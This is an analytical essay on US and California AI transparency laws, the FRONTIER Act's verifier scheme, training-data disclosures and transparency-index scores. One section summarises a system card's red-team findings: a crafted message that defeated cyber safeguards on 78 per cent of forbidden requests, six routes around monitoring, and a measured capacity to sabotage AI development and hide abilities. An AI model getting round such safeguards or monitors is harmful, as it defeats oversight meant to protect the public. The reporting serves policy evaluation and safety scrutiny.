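- Any frontier developer must publish release reports and report critical safety incidents.
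- A large frontier developer, with more than 50 million dollars in revenue and at least one billion in spending on AI development, must also publish a framework, send officials a confidential summary of internal-use risks every three months and hire an auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer, with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending, must in addition retain a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months.

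The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier must judge, under the bill, whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the danger. This test is hard to apply because it requires weighing benefits such as faster medical research against dangers such as a small chance of a pandemic. The bill prescribes no method, so each would-be verifier proposes its own, and an Under Secretary of Commerce decides whether to license that verifier.

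The verifier sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't soften it first. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report again within a week. Officials can also order an assessment outside this cycle, for instance after a critical safety incident.

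Several provisions are stricter than the state laws they resemble. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer that redacts a published document must send the Under Secretary the full version, though the drafting is untidy because another clause gives officials only a redacted copy of the yearly audit. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence, so total penalties could grow large despite the familiar limit of one million dollars per violation.

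The bill would make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim was killed or seriously injured and wilful misconduct was shown by clear and convincing evidence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the idea of licensed private verifiers, welcomed the bill, arguing that competing firms can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. It also described the verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes, but under the bill they would be held accountable mostly by the threat of losing a licence and hardly at all by the courts. In its blueprint, ARI accepts limited protection from lawsuits while the government is checking the same things, but rejects it once the public depends on the private verifier. ARI seems right about this, because a verifier has little reason to deliver bad news when its client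 pays its fees and it can't be sued for carelessness.

Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps early, instead of waiting until a catastrophe is imminent. A verifier may recommend corrections, and the company must respond to them, but it does not have to make them.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

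### California's second attempt

Newsom began moving towards outside verification with his executive order of 18 September 2026, which asked experts to consider placing verifiers permanently inside AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order also raised the idea of having outsiders verify the frameworks, release reports and risk assessments that developers already owe under state law. This would add an outside check that SB 53's documents currently lack.

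The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November went further. CalMatters reported that under them the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The four experts suggested that California consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development. They would also have to show they could shut a model down in an emergency. Random Lengths News added that independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment.

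Some of the new recommendations would restore provisions that the legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and ended whistleblower protection for contractors. The recommendations would bring back outside checks and protect both contractors and former employees. One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for confidential reporting. The two ideas complement each other, because an official who receives a confidential report still needs to know whether it is true.

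None of this was law in early December 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, promised to move quickly on legislation. In the remarks CalMatters quoted, he mentioned incident reporting and shutdown powers but not independent testing, which would cost more and take longer to set up.

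The best objection to all these plans is that there may not be enough people to carry them out. ARI says there is no healthy market in private verification today, and it doubts that government staff could continuously examine every developer. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to share the worry. The bill's verification duty would begin only a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence, and congressional auditors would report on the market every year. So even if Congress passed the bill, it could be a long time before any verifier produced a report.

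It is also difficult to keep auditors independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies because they want to be invited back. Having the state assign auditors would relieve that pressure, but they would still depend on a company's staff to explain its systems.

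Supporters of public reports can also argue that verification requires readers to trust the verifier instead of the developer. A reader who could not check the developer's claim can't check the verifier's either, and sees only a redacted report. In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, Newsom warned that a badly aimed law could give the public "a false sense of security". A certificate based on weak tests could create more false security than a vague report, because people are more likely to believe the certificate.

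### Doubts about mandates themselves

The broadest attack on disclosure laws predates frontier AI. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider surveyed American rules that make one party inform another. Lenders must tell borrowers their loan terms, for example, doctors must tell patients the medical risks, and police must tell criminal suspects their rights. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded that these rules mostly fail to inform people or improve their decisions.

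Critics of mandated disclosure argue that it depends on three groups doing difficult things in turn. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to present it usefully, and readers then have to find it, understand it and act on it. The law fails if any one group does. Readers usually fail, because every new document competes with all the others for their attention. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway because it looks cheap and provokes less opposition than telling companies how to behave. It can then do harm by taking the place of a rule that would have worked.

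The political part of this argument fits SB 53 well. Negotiations in 2025 removed the bill's audits and cut its maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to one million, leaving mainly requirements to produce documents.

The argument about readers applies less well to frontier AI reports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote mainly about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as a patient signing a consent form, while these reports have specialist readers, as the scoring projects described earlier show. And if disclosure has failed, a legislature could just as well respond by regulating the models directly, which is closer to what ARI wants, as by leaving companies alone.

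Business groups make narrower complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in part, they called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state. They said a million-dollar fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also preferred to exempt trade secrets and security information from disclosure, so that companies would not have to justify each redaction. The printed excerpt includes no estimate of compliance costs.

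The letter's case against the quarterly summaries is weaker where it quotes the state's own working group. In the quoted passage, the group advises care in publishing specific vulnerabilities and early notice to those who can fix them, and sending a summary to a restricted office is surely one way to take that care.

The same groups objected that the law singles out companies by revenue. They argued that a small firm can build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The working group had made this point too. It is a good point, but it supports a law that covers more developers, and these groups oppose a mandate.

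The complaint about differing state laws has more support in Congress. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, from which they later split off the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. It was the third attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill, and an attempt through the yearly defence bill also failed. Labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the June draft within hours.

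State laws on frontier safety reports have so far differed less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Three states have such laws, and they share most of their text. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept a federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting duty, if the federal rule is at least as strict. ARI would let companies nationwide satisfy a state duty by meeting an equally protective federal one, while leaving states free to demand more. But the differences may grow. If California adopts a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents while New York and Illinois keep 72 hours, the states will again differ on a rule that companies must follow in a crisis.

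People who want fewer mandates often prefer voluntary commitments, and the case for these is stronger than it first seems. Well before any state required it, the leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. A voluntary promise can also be more ambitious, because a company doesn't risk a penalty by falling short of it. Anthropic's separate voluntary policy, which may go further than its legal one, roughly fits this argument.

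Anthropic nevertheless supported SB 53. Its letter to the committee gave the best argument against the voluntary approach, which is that as models become more powerful, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work in order to compete. ARI raises another problem for opponents of regulation. It says the Trump administration already prevents some releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, companies without a reporting law are still subject to government control, but have less idea what the government wants.

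### The facts on which the four views part

Each view rests on predictions that evidence could support or undermine.

- Do thin reports fill out? Supporters of public reports expect comparison and criticism to draw out more detail each year. ARI expects weak promises to stay weak until the government sets a minimum. Kolt and colleagues put more faith in narrowing the audience, and the argument of Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggests that reports may grow longer without becoming more useful.
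- Who acts on a report? The public case needs specialists, journalists or customers to put pressure on a developer. Confidential reporting needs capable officials, and verification needs examiners who will deliver bad news. Sceptics of mandates expect most reports to change nothing.
- When does the important information appear? A release report arrives too late if the main danger comes from internal use, and a quarterly report can miss a sudden change. ARI wants both quarterly and four-day filings, while the Californian trade groups think even quarterly summaries are too frequent. Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open.
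- Must officials be able to demand more between reports? The FRONTIER Act's sponsors think so. Those who favour voluntary commitments assume that a company will share what matters when officials ask, and supporters of fixed public reports need the schedule to catch most problems by itself.
- How much harm would publication do? Kolt and colleagues would keep training details from everyone but government. The trade groups fear leaks even from a restricted office. Supporters of public reports think companies could safely publish much more than they do, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would let officials overrule a redaction in a verifier's report.
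- Would developers disclose as much if no law required it? Supporters of voluntary commitments point to what companies published before 2026. Anthropic, ARI and the authors of the state laws expect competition to wear those habits away.

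## How much the first reports said

A thin report covers the headings the law requires but is too vague to check or compare. A reader can apply three tests to any claim in a report:

- Is it specific? A specific claim rules something out. "We test our models for dangerous capabilities" would be true of almost any developer.
- Can readers compare it? They can if another company has reported the same thing in the same terms.
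- Could an outsider check it? Someone without the company's help would need a way to find out that the claim was false, for example by rerunning a public test.

A claim can be specific but hard to compare or check. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a new model had solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI built the simulations itself, so readers can't compare the result with a rival's or repeat the test. A ticked box on an official form is easy to compare, but it may cover such a wide range that readers learn almost nothing from it.

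### Before reporting was compulsory

In early 2025 the leading developers decided for themselves when to document a model and in how much detail. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

That spring the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also published the first reports under the Hiroshima process, a voluntary scheme that grew out of G7 talks on AI. Companies answered a common questionnaire, so readers could find each company's reply to the same question. But the replies were hard to compare because companies wrote them in their own words and the OECD did not audit them.

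### Training data in California

The first compulsory documents in California dealt with training data, not catastrophic risk. They were required by Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a 2024 law that took effect on the same day as SB 53 and applies to far more companies. It covers anyone, regardless of size, who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. The law firm Jones Day (2025) counted 12 required disclosures, including the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points and the period of collection. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, requires a developer to post the documentation before it releases a system and again before each substantial modification.

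OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published documents by 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. xAI also published one, while suing to block the law.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers all the company's systems together. It gives definite answers on three of the 12 items: OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and still does, it first used its datasets in 2021, and it trains on synthetic data. OpenAI described the size of its datasets only as "trillions of tokens", with no separate figures for text, images, audio and video.

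OpenAI answers most of the other items with a phrase. Some of the data "may be protected by copyright" and some "may include personal information". OpenAI processes its datasets with "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. The law also requires developers to state whether they bought or licensed their data, but OpenAI wrote that it partners with third parties "to access" data, which could mean buying or licensing.

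Google's statement is similarly brief. In their review *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Stanford researchers Shen, Liu and colleagues found that the statement covers all of Google's generative AI, from Ads and Search to YouTube and Gemini, so a reader can't tell which data went into which product. Google was a little franker than OpenAI about personal information, saying that some of its datasets include it.

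Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) addresses the items one by one, so the answers are easy to find, but each is only a sentence or two long. For example, the company wrote that its datasets serve the purpose of its models by furthering its mission to unite emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence".

Anthropic published the longest of these documents. Shen and colleagues thought it was also the most detailed and credited Anthropic with trying to cover every required item. But the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had identified a specific dataset.

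The harshest review of Anthropic's document was Tyler Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* Johnston founded The Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he is not neutral, but readers can check most of his objections against the document. Anthropic said its datasets contained "billions of tokens". Meta trained a single 2024 model, Llama 3, on 15 trillion, so Anthropic's figure is probably too low by a factor of thousands. OpenAI's document is much shorter but gives a plausible order of magnitude.

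Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected its data. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and found no such dates. The law also requires the dates when Anthropic first used the datasets, and he could not find those either. Anthropic wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that web pages or acquired data contain it, which would be true of any company that trains on the web.

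Johnston's most serious objection is that he could find no obvious place in Anthropic's document for books the company scanned itself. Anthropic hired an executive in 2024 to obtain books on a huge scale for scanning, but in the document it attributes its training data mainly to web crawling and commercial deals with third parties. Johnston allows that Anthropic might classify the books as third-party data, and he leaves it to regulators and courts to decide how vague an answer is allowed to be.

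Johnston suspected that Anthropic had used Claude to write the document, and a detection tool classified all of it as AI-generated. In a more telling experiment, he gave Claude the text of the statute and had it write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary developer. Some of its phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. Claude had no real developer to describe, so the matching phrases are almost certainly too general to inform anyone.

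Outsiders can do little to check any of these documents. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it, so a failed attempt to extract a book does not prove that the developer left it out. Questioning a model also can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data. They consider the broad figures that AB 2013 allows too general to verify with access to the model alone. They conclude that none of the three big companies' documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how anyone trains a model.

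### Seven pages on a European form

The European training-content summary is a fairer test of what a template can do, because OpenAI has filled in the European template and has also answered similar questions in California without a template. OpenAI completed its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September 2026, the day before it put the model on the EU market.

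The European document is much more informative than the Californian one. In it, OpenAI covered one model, named its web crawler, GPTBot, and gave 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of the data. It disclosed that it had trained the model on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, subject to users' privacy settings. It also named its own models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. The Californian document, at 270 words, mentions user data and synthetic data only in general terms and names neither the crawler nor the models.

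But OpenAI was vague again in the parts of the form that allowed prose answers. It named only one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and described the rest in general terms. The template calls for the names of the most heavily scraped domains, but OpenAI listed only types of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

OpenAI also avoided a yes-or-no question about commercial licences. Every other such question in the document has two boxes, but this one has a third, marked "Other", which OpenAI ticked. It explained that it enters "broad partnerships" that may include access to content that isn't public.

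The boxes for training data size are not much more informative. OpenAI ticked the highest band for text, images, audio and video. For text, that band covers anything above ten trillion tokens, so a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 500 trillion would get the same tick. Once the largest developers are all in the top band, their answers can be compared but won't show any difference in size.

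Readers can cross-check two documents from the same company. In its California document, OpenAI wrote that it started collecting data in about 2018. In its European document, it wrote that its crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so it may have counted pages that someone else had archived, but it doesn't explain the difference in either document.

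OpenAI's first summaries for two older models look late. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, only days before enforcement began. By then, the duty for new models had applied for almost a year. GPT-5.2 was in use by early February 2026, when OpenAI compared a newer model with it. If OpenAI was offering GPT-5.2 in Europe by then, its summary was almost six months late at best.

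### A detailed safety report and an imaginary brief one

Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. OpenAI followed with a separate document for the law in May 2026, if the news site TensorFeed has the date right. In the meantime OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous capabilities and specifies the safeguards a model needs at each.

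In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues listed the level of detail a framework needs among the choices California was still making as it put the law into effect.

Release reports are easier to judge because SB 53 lists what they must contain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, is one of the first substantial reports since the law took effect. It describes a model designed to write software with little supervision. The table compares it with an invented report that gives the shortest answers a developer might try to defend.

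| Item in SB 53 | GPT-5.3-Codex System Card | Invented brief report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | OpenAI hosts the card on its own site | A web address |
| Way to contact the developer | None in the card | An email address |
| Release date | 5 February 2026 | A date |
| Languages supported | No list | "English and other major languages" |
| Kinds of output | Clear only from context: text, code and commands | "Text" |
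| Intended uses | Long coding tasks that involve research and tools; not conversation | "Software development" |
| General restrictions | No malicious cyber activity; identity checks for frequent users of risky functions | "Users must follow our policies" |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Nine main in-house tests on biology, cyberattacks and AI research, with methods | "We assessed the model under our framework" |
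| Results | Scores, comparisons with older models, and a list of attacks the model failed to carry out | "We found the remaining risk acceptable" |
| Outside evaluators | Four, each with findings | "Outside experts tested the model" |
| Other steps under the framework | Safety training, monitoring, account bans and 3,526 hours of attempts to defeat the safeguards | "We applied suitable safeguards" |

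If each item counts as one point, the invented report scores 11 out of 11. The real one scores eight, or nine if the item on kinds of output is judged generously. OpenAI may give the contact details and languages elsewhere on its website, and a court might reject some of the invented answers. But anyone who checked compliance by counting headings would rate the invented report higher, even though it contains no substantive information.

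Applying the three tests instead of the checklist shows the difference between the invented report and OpenAI's card. The answers in the last four rows of the invented report would fit almost any model, but OpenAI's card contains findings that a company would rather not publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took about ten hours to write a single message that could defeat the safeguards. With up to 200 attempts per request, the message worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests. Testers in OpenAI's own exercise found six complete ways around its monitoring system. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that its other safeguards would catch misuse and that it would fix the gaps.

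Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested how well the model could sabotage AI development when instructed to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular, a security firm, found that the model solved 86 per cent of simulated network attacks but none of the challenges in a harder test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

The detail also exposes a small mistake. OpenAI's text credits an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with solving a scenario called Leaked Token, but the results table shows that model failing and GPT-5.2-Codex passing. The totals match the table, so the text is probably wrong. Readers could not have caught the mistake if OpenAI had reported only that the tests went well.

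The card is less useful for comparing and checking results. The network simulations are OpenAI's own, and the company keeps one of its biology tests private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. It did use CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications, but ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. At launch, users could reach the model only through OpenAI's Codex product, not through the usual programming interface, which made it harder for outsiders to run their own tests.

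### The allegation against OpenAI

Within days, the card had become the main evidence in a public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said that this level required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

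OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. In the card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a future version.

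Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in the rules before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The card supports part of the allegation. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a full safeguards report on internal deployment. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the framework required more than OpenAI had in place.

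The card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy that would make the model dangerous, but also that the cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. The model's autonomy may have improved without becoming dangerous, but OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Outsiders can't tell from the card whether the model is dangerously autonomous, and OpenAI apparently couldn't tell with much certainty either.

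Johnston called the possible violation embarrassing, given how little SB 53 requires. But the case gives other companies a reason to write looser plans. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published a threshold, disclosed that it was treating the model as having crossed that threshold, and described the safeguards it used.

### Why a vague report is easy to defend

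Secrecy can't explain all of the vagueness in these documents, though companies often attribute vague answers to trade secrets or security and are sometimes right. OpenAI stated when it began collecting data, so Anthropic's own start date is unlikely to be a valuable secret, and Inflection AI's sentence about emotional intelligence doesn't protect any secret.

The statutes are partly to blame. According to Shen and colleagues, an early version of AB 2013 required "a description" of the datasets. After opponents complained about feasibility, vague definitions and trade secrets, lawmakers reduced this to "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the number of data points. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that they never defined "high-level". Any company can now use the looser wording, even if it has nothing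 to hide.

SB 53 has the same weakness where it requires "summaries" of risk assessments. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. But leaving a fact out of a summary is arguably not a redaction, so the developer would not have to disclose the omission.

California has no official template for either law. The law firm Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) offered companies a questionnaire and template for AB 2013. A private template can save a company work, but a law firm writes it to limit its clients' legal risk. Comparing OpenAI's two documents suggests that an official form helps, mainly where it requires a name, a date or a ticked box. The form did little where OpenAI could answer with a paragraph.

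The first companies also had no earlier report to match. According to Goodwin's alert, republished by Mondaq, many developers appeared to be waiting for the big companies to go first and would probably base their own answers on those examples. When the most closely watched companies answer each item with only a phrase, smaller ones have little reason to write much more.

The last cause is liability. Under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, a precise claim is riskier than a vague one because it is easier to prove false. Similarly, after American food companies had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting, according to Shen and colleagues. The phrase "may include personal information" protects AI developers in a similar way, because it is true whether the dataset contains a few stray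 addresses or millions of private messages.

Vague statements carry some risk because they can still mislead, as "billions of tokens" probably does. SB 53's good-faith exemption also gives an honest company some room to be specific and turn out wrong. But companies face little pressure to be specific. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Under SB 53, as the law firm Steptoe notes, whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but private parties can't sue over the reports themselves. Courts will have few chances to decide what counts as a summary unless the attorney general brings a case.

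### Long reports can fail their readers too

Some people would object that the first reports contained too much information. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a 212-page system card on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Few customers or legislators will read that much about one model, especially when the next may come out soon.

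Even the shorter OpenAI card is hard to read. Many of its results appear only in charts, and the older models used for comparison change from test to test. Even a headline figure can be misleading. OpenAI reports a pass rate on the simulated network attacks of 47 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking has no result for four of the 15 scenarios, and OpenAI counts these as failures. Without them, its rate would be 64 per cent. That would be too flattering, since GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, but readers have to work through the table to find out that the two rates are based on different sets of tests.

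Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 on ten principles. It gives the law only partial credit for transparency, because the law produces plenty of disclosure but includes no check on whether readers understand what is disclosed.

The objection holds for ordinary readers. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to American home loans, where borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms and predatory lending continues. They propose writing for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain the contents to everyone else. This happened in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, when a small watchdog group found one significant passage in a long technical document and within five days a national magazine was explaining it.

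A long report with specific claims is a smaller problem than one that omits facts, because a specialist can shorten a report but can't recover what the company left out. A longer report is not necessarily more accurate. Anthropic's AB 2013 document was the longest of its group but described the size of its datasets less accurately than OpenAI's 270-word document.

### The reports that outsiders can't judge

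None of this applies to the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. By early December 2026, a large developer on California's default schedule should have sent about three of them to the Office of Emergency Services. Only the companies and the office may read them, so the public doesn't know how long or detailed they are, which models they cover or whether any company has chosen a slower schedule.

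OpenAI wrote briefly about the subject in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. It said it had started monitoring its internally deployed models about five months earlier and now covered all internal Codex use through its standard tools. It believed the monitoring gave some indication that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, but it published no supporting figures. Its confidential summaries may include such figures, or they may contain no more than the card does.

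## Whether thin reports fill out over later cycles

Supporters of public reporting expect comparison and criticism to make later reports fuller than the first. California's law is less than a year old, so nobody can yet test this on its reports. The closest evidence comes from a voluntary project that has scored AI developers three times and from older laws that have made companies in other industries report for years.

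### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for every question on which the developer has published enough information.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent every company its provisional score and invited objections. These exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), so a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into replying.

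The index's average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The index itself changed over that period, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in disclosure alone.

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers asked 19 companies for reports, and 14 sent one. In 2023 the researchers had instead gathered what companies had already published. The reports contained new information on about 17 questions per company, though some of it was modest, such as confirmation that a company hadn't used human labour to create its training data.

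The researchers then rewrote the questions for 2025, keeping only nine unchanged, reworking 36 and adding 55 new ones. Many became harder to score on. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had announced that the questions would change as the field did. Changing them keeps the index relevant but makes it a poor way to measure trends.

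Participation also fell, with only seven companies submitting reports for 2025. The researchers compiled reports on another six, including Anthropic, and those scored roughly half as high as the ones companies wrote themselves.

Comparing the same companies across editions removes some of these problems. The researchers scored five of the largest American developers every year:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
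|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores each for Anthropic and Meta. The table uses 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta, the scores that fit the paper's overall average.

All five scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Harder questions probably explain part of the fall, but they can't explain why companies' scores diverged so much. IBM rose from 64 to 95 on the same harder questions, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. The gap between IBM and Meta grew from four points in 2024 to 64 in 2025.

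Withdrawn answers are better evidence than scores because they don't depend on how anyone words or weighs the questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but none for Llama 4. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how human reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke its usage rules, but its card for the later o3 model contained much less on the subject.

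These cases contradict the hope that disclosure is hard to reverse. Each new model needs a new document, and a company can leave out what it disclosed before without formally retracting anything. Wan and colleagues link the withdrawals to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market.

Answers also became longer and more uniform in 2025, partly because the researchers supplied examples to copy. Some of the extra length came from refusals to answer. Anthropic gave the same statement about protecting its competitive advantages for 27 of the 100 questions, and Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the answer to 33.

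The scores for safety reporting are less discouraging than the overall scores. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60 per cent of the available points on risks and 80 per cent on safeguards, well above the averages of 32 and 37 per cent. Neither earned any points on computing power. A company can become more secretive about how it built a model while still reporting its safety tests, and SB 53 deals with the tests. But only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation.

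The index is voluntary, and Wan and colleagues believe the EU's new rules came too late to affect the 2025 scores, so it tests whether public comparison alone makes companies disclose more. The effect on the largest developers was temporary at best. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

### Why some disclosure systems improve

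*Full Disclosure* (2007), by the public policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines why some disclosure systems improve over time while others decay. It describes a cycle of action and response. Readers must find the information useful enough to change what they do. The company must then notice that change and find it worthwhile to change its own conduct.

One of their examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles post in their windows. Diners see the letter as they are choosing where to eat, and they can use it without understanding food safety. An owner with a poor grade can watch them walk past, and so can tell without a survey that the grade matters.

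Companies bear the cost of reporting and usually prefer to report less, while each reader gains too little from a better report to have a strong reason to campaign for one. Fung, Graham and Weil therefore expect disclosure to improve where organised groups act on readers' behalf, or where some companies profit from disclosing more than their rivals.

IBM's score fits this account. The company sells mainly to businesses, which take on some of the legal risk when they build a product on its models, and it advertises its care over training data. The four developers in the 2025 index that sold mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that also served consumers averaged about 30. This is only suggestive, because all four business suppliers wrote their own reports and most of the others did not. Amazon also scored only 39 despite selling to businesses.

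Four features should make the cycle more likely to work. A common template helps readers compare companies. A named reviewer ensures that at least one competent person reads each report. A penalty for incomplete reports gives a company a reason to answer even when no customer cares. Organised readers, such as a trade association, investor group or campaign group, can act on what they find. Four older reporting regimes had these features in different combinations.

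### Germany's complaint reports

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It required social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months on how they handled them, within a month of the end of each period.

The act listed the subjects that a report had to cover, and the Federal Office of Justice monitored compliance. But the act let the networks design their own complaint procedures, which made the figures nearly impossible to compare. Facebook had two complaint channels and counted only the complaints that arrived through the one it had created for the act, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019).

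The second cycle of reports was no better. For the second half of 2018, Twitter reported 256,462 complaints and YouTube 250,957, while Facebook reported 500. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that observers attributed Facebook's low count to its complicated complaint procedure. A reader who took the numbers at face value would have concluded that Facebook had almost no illegal content.

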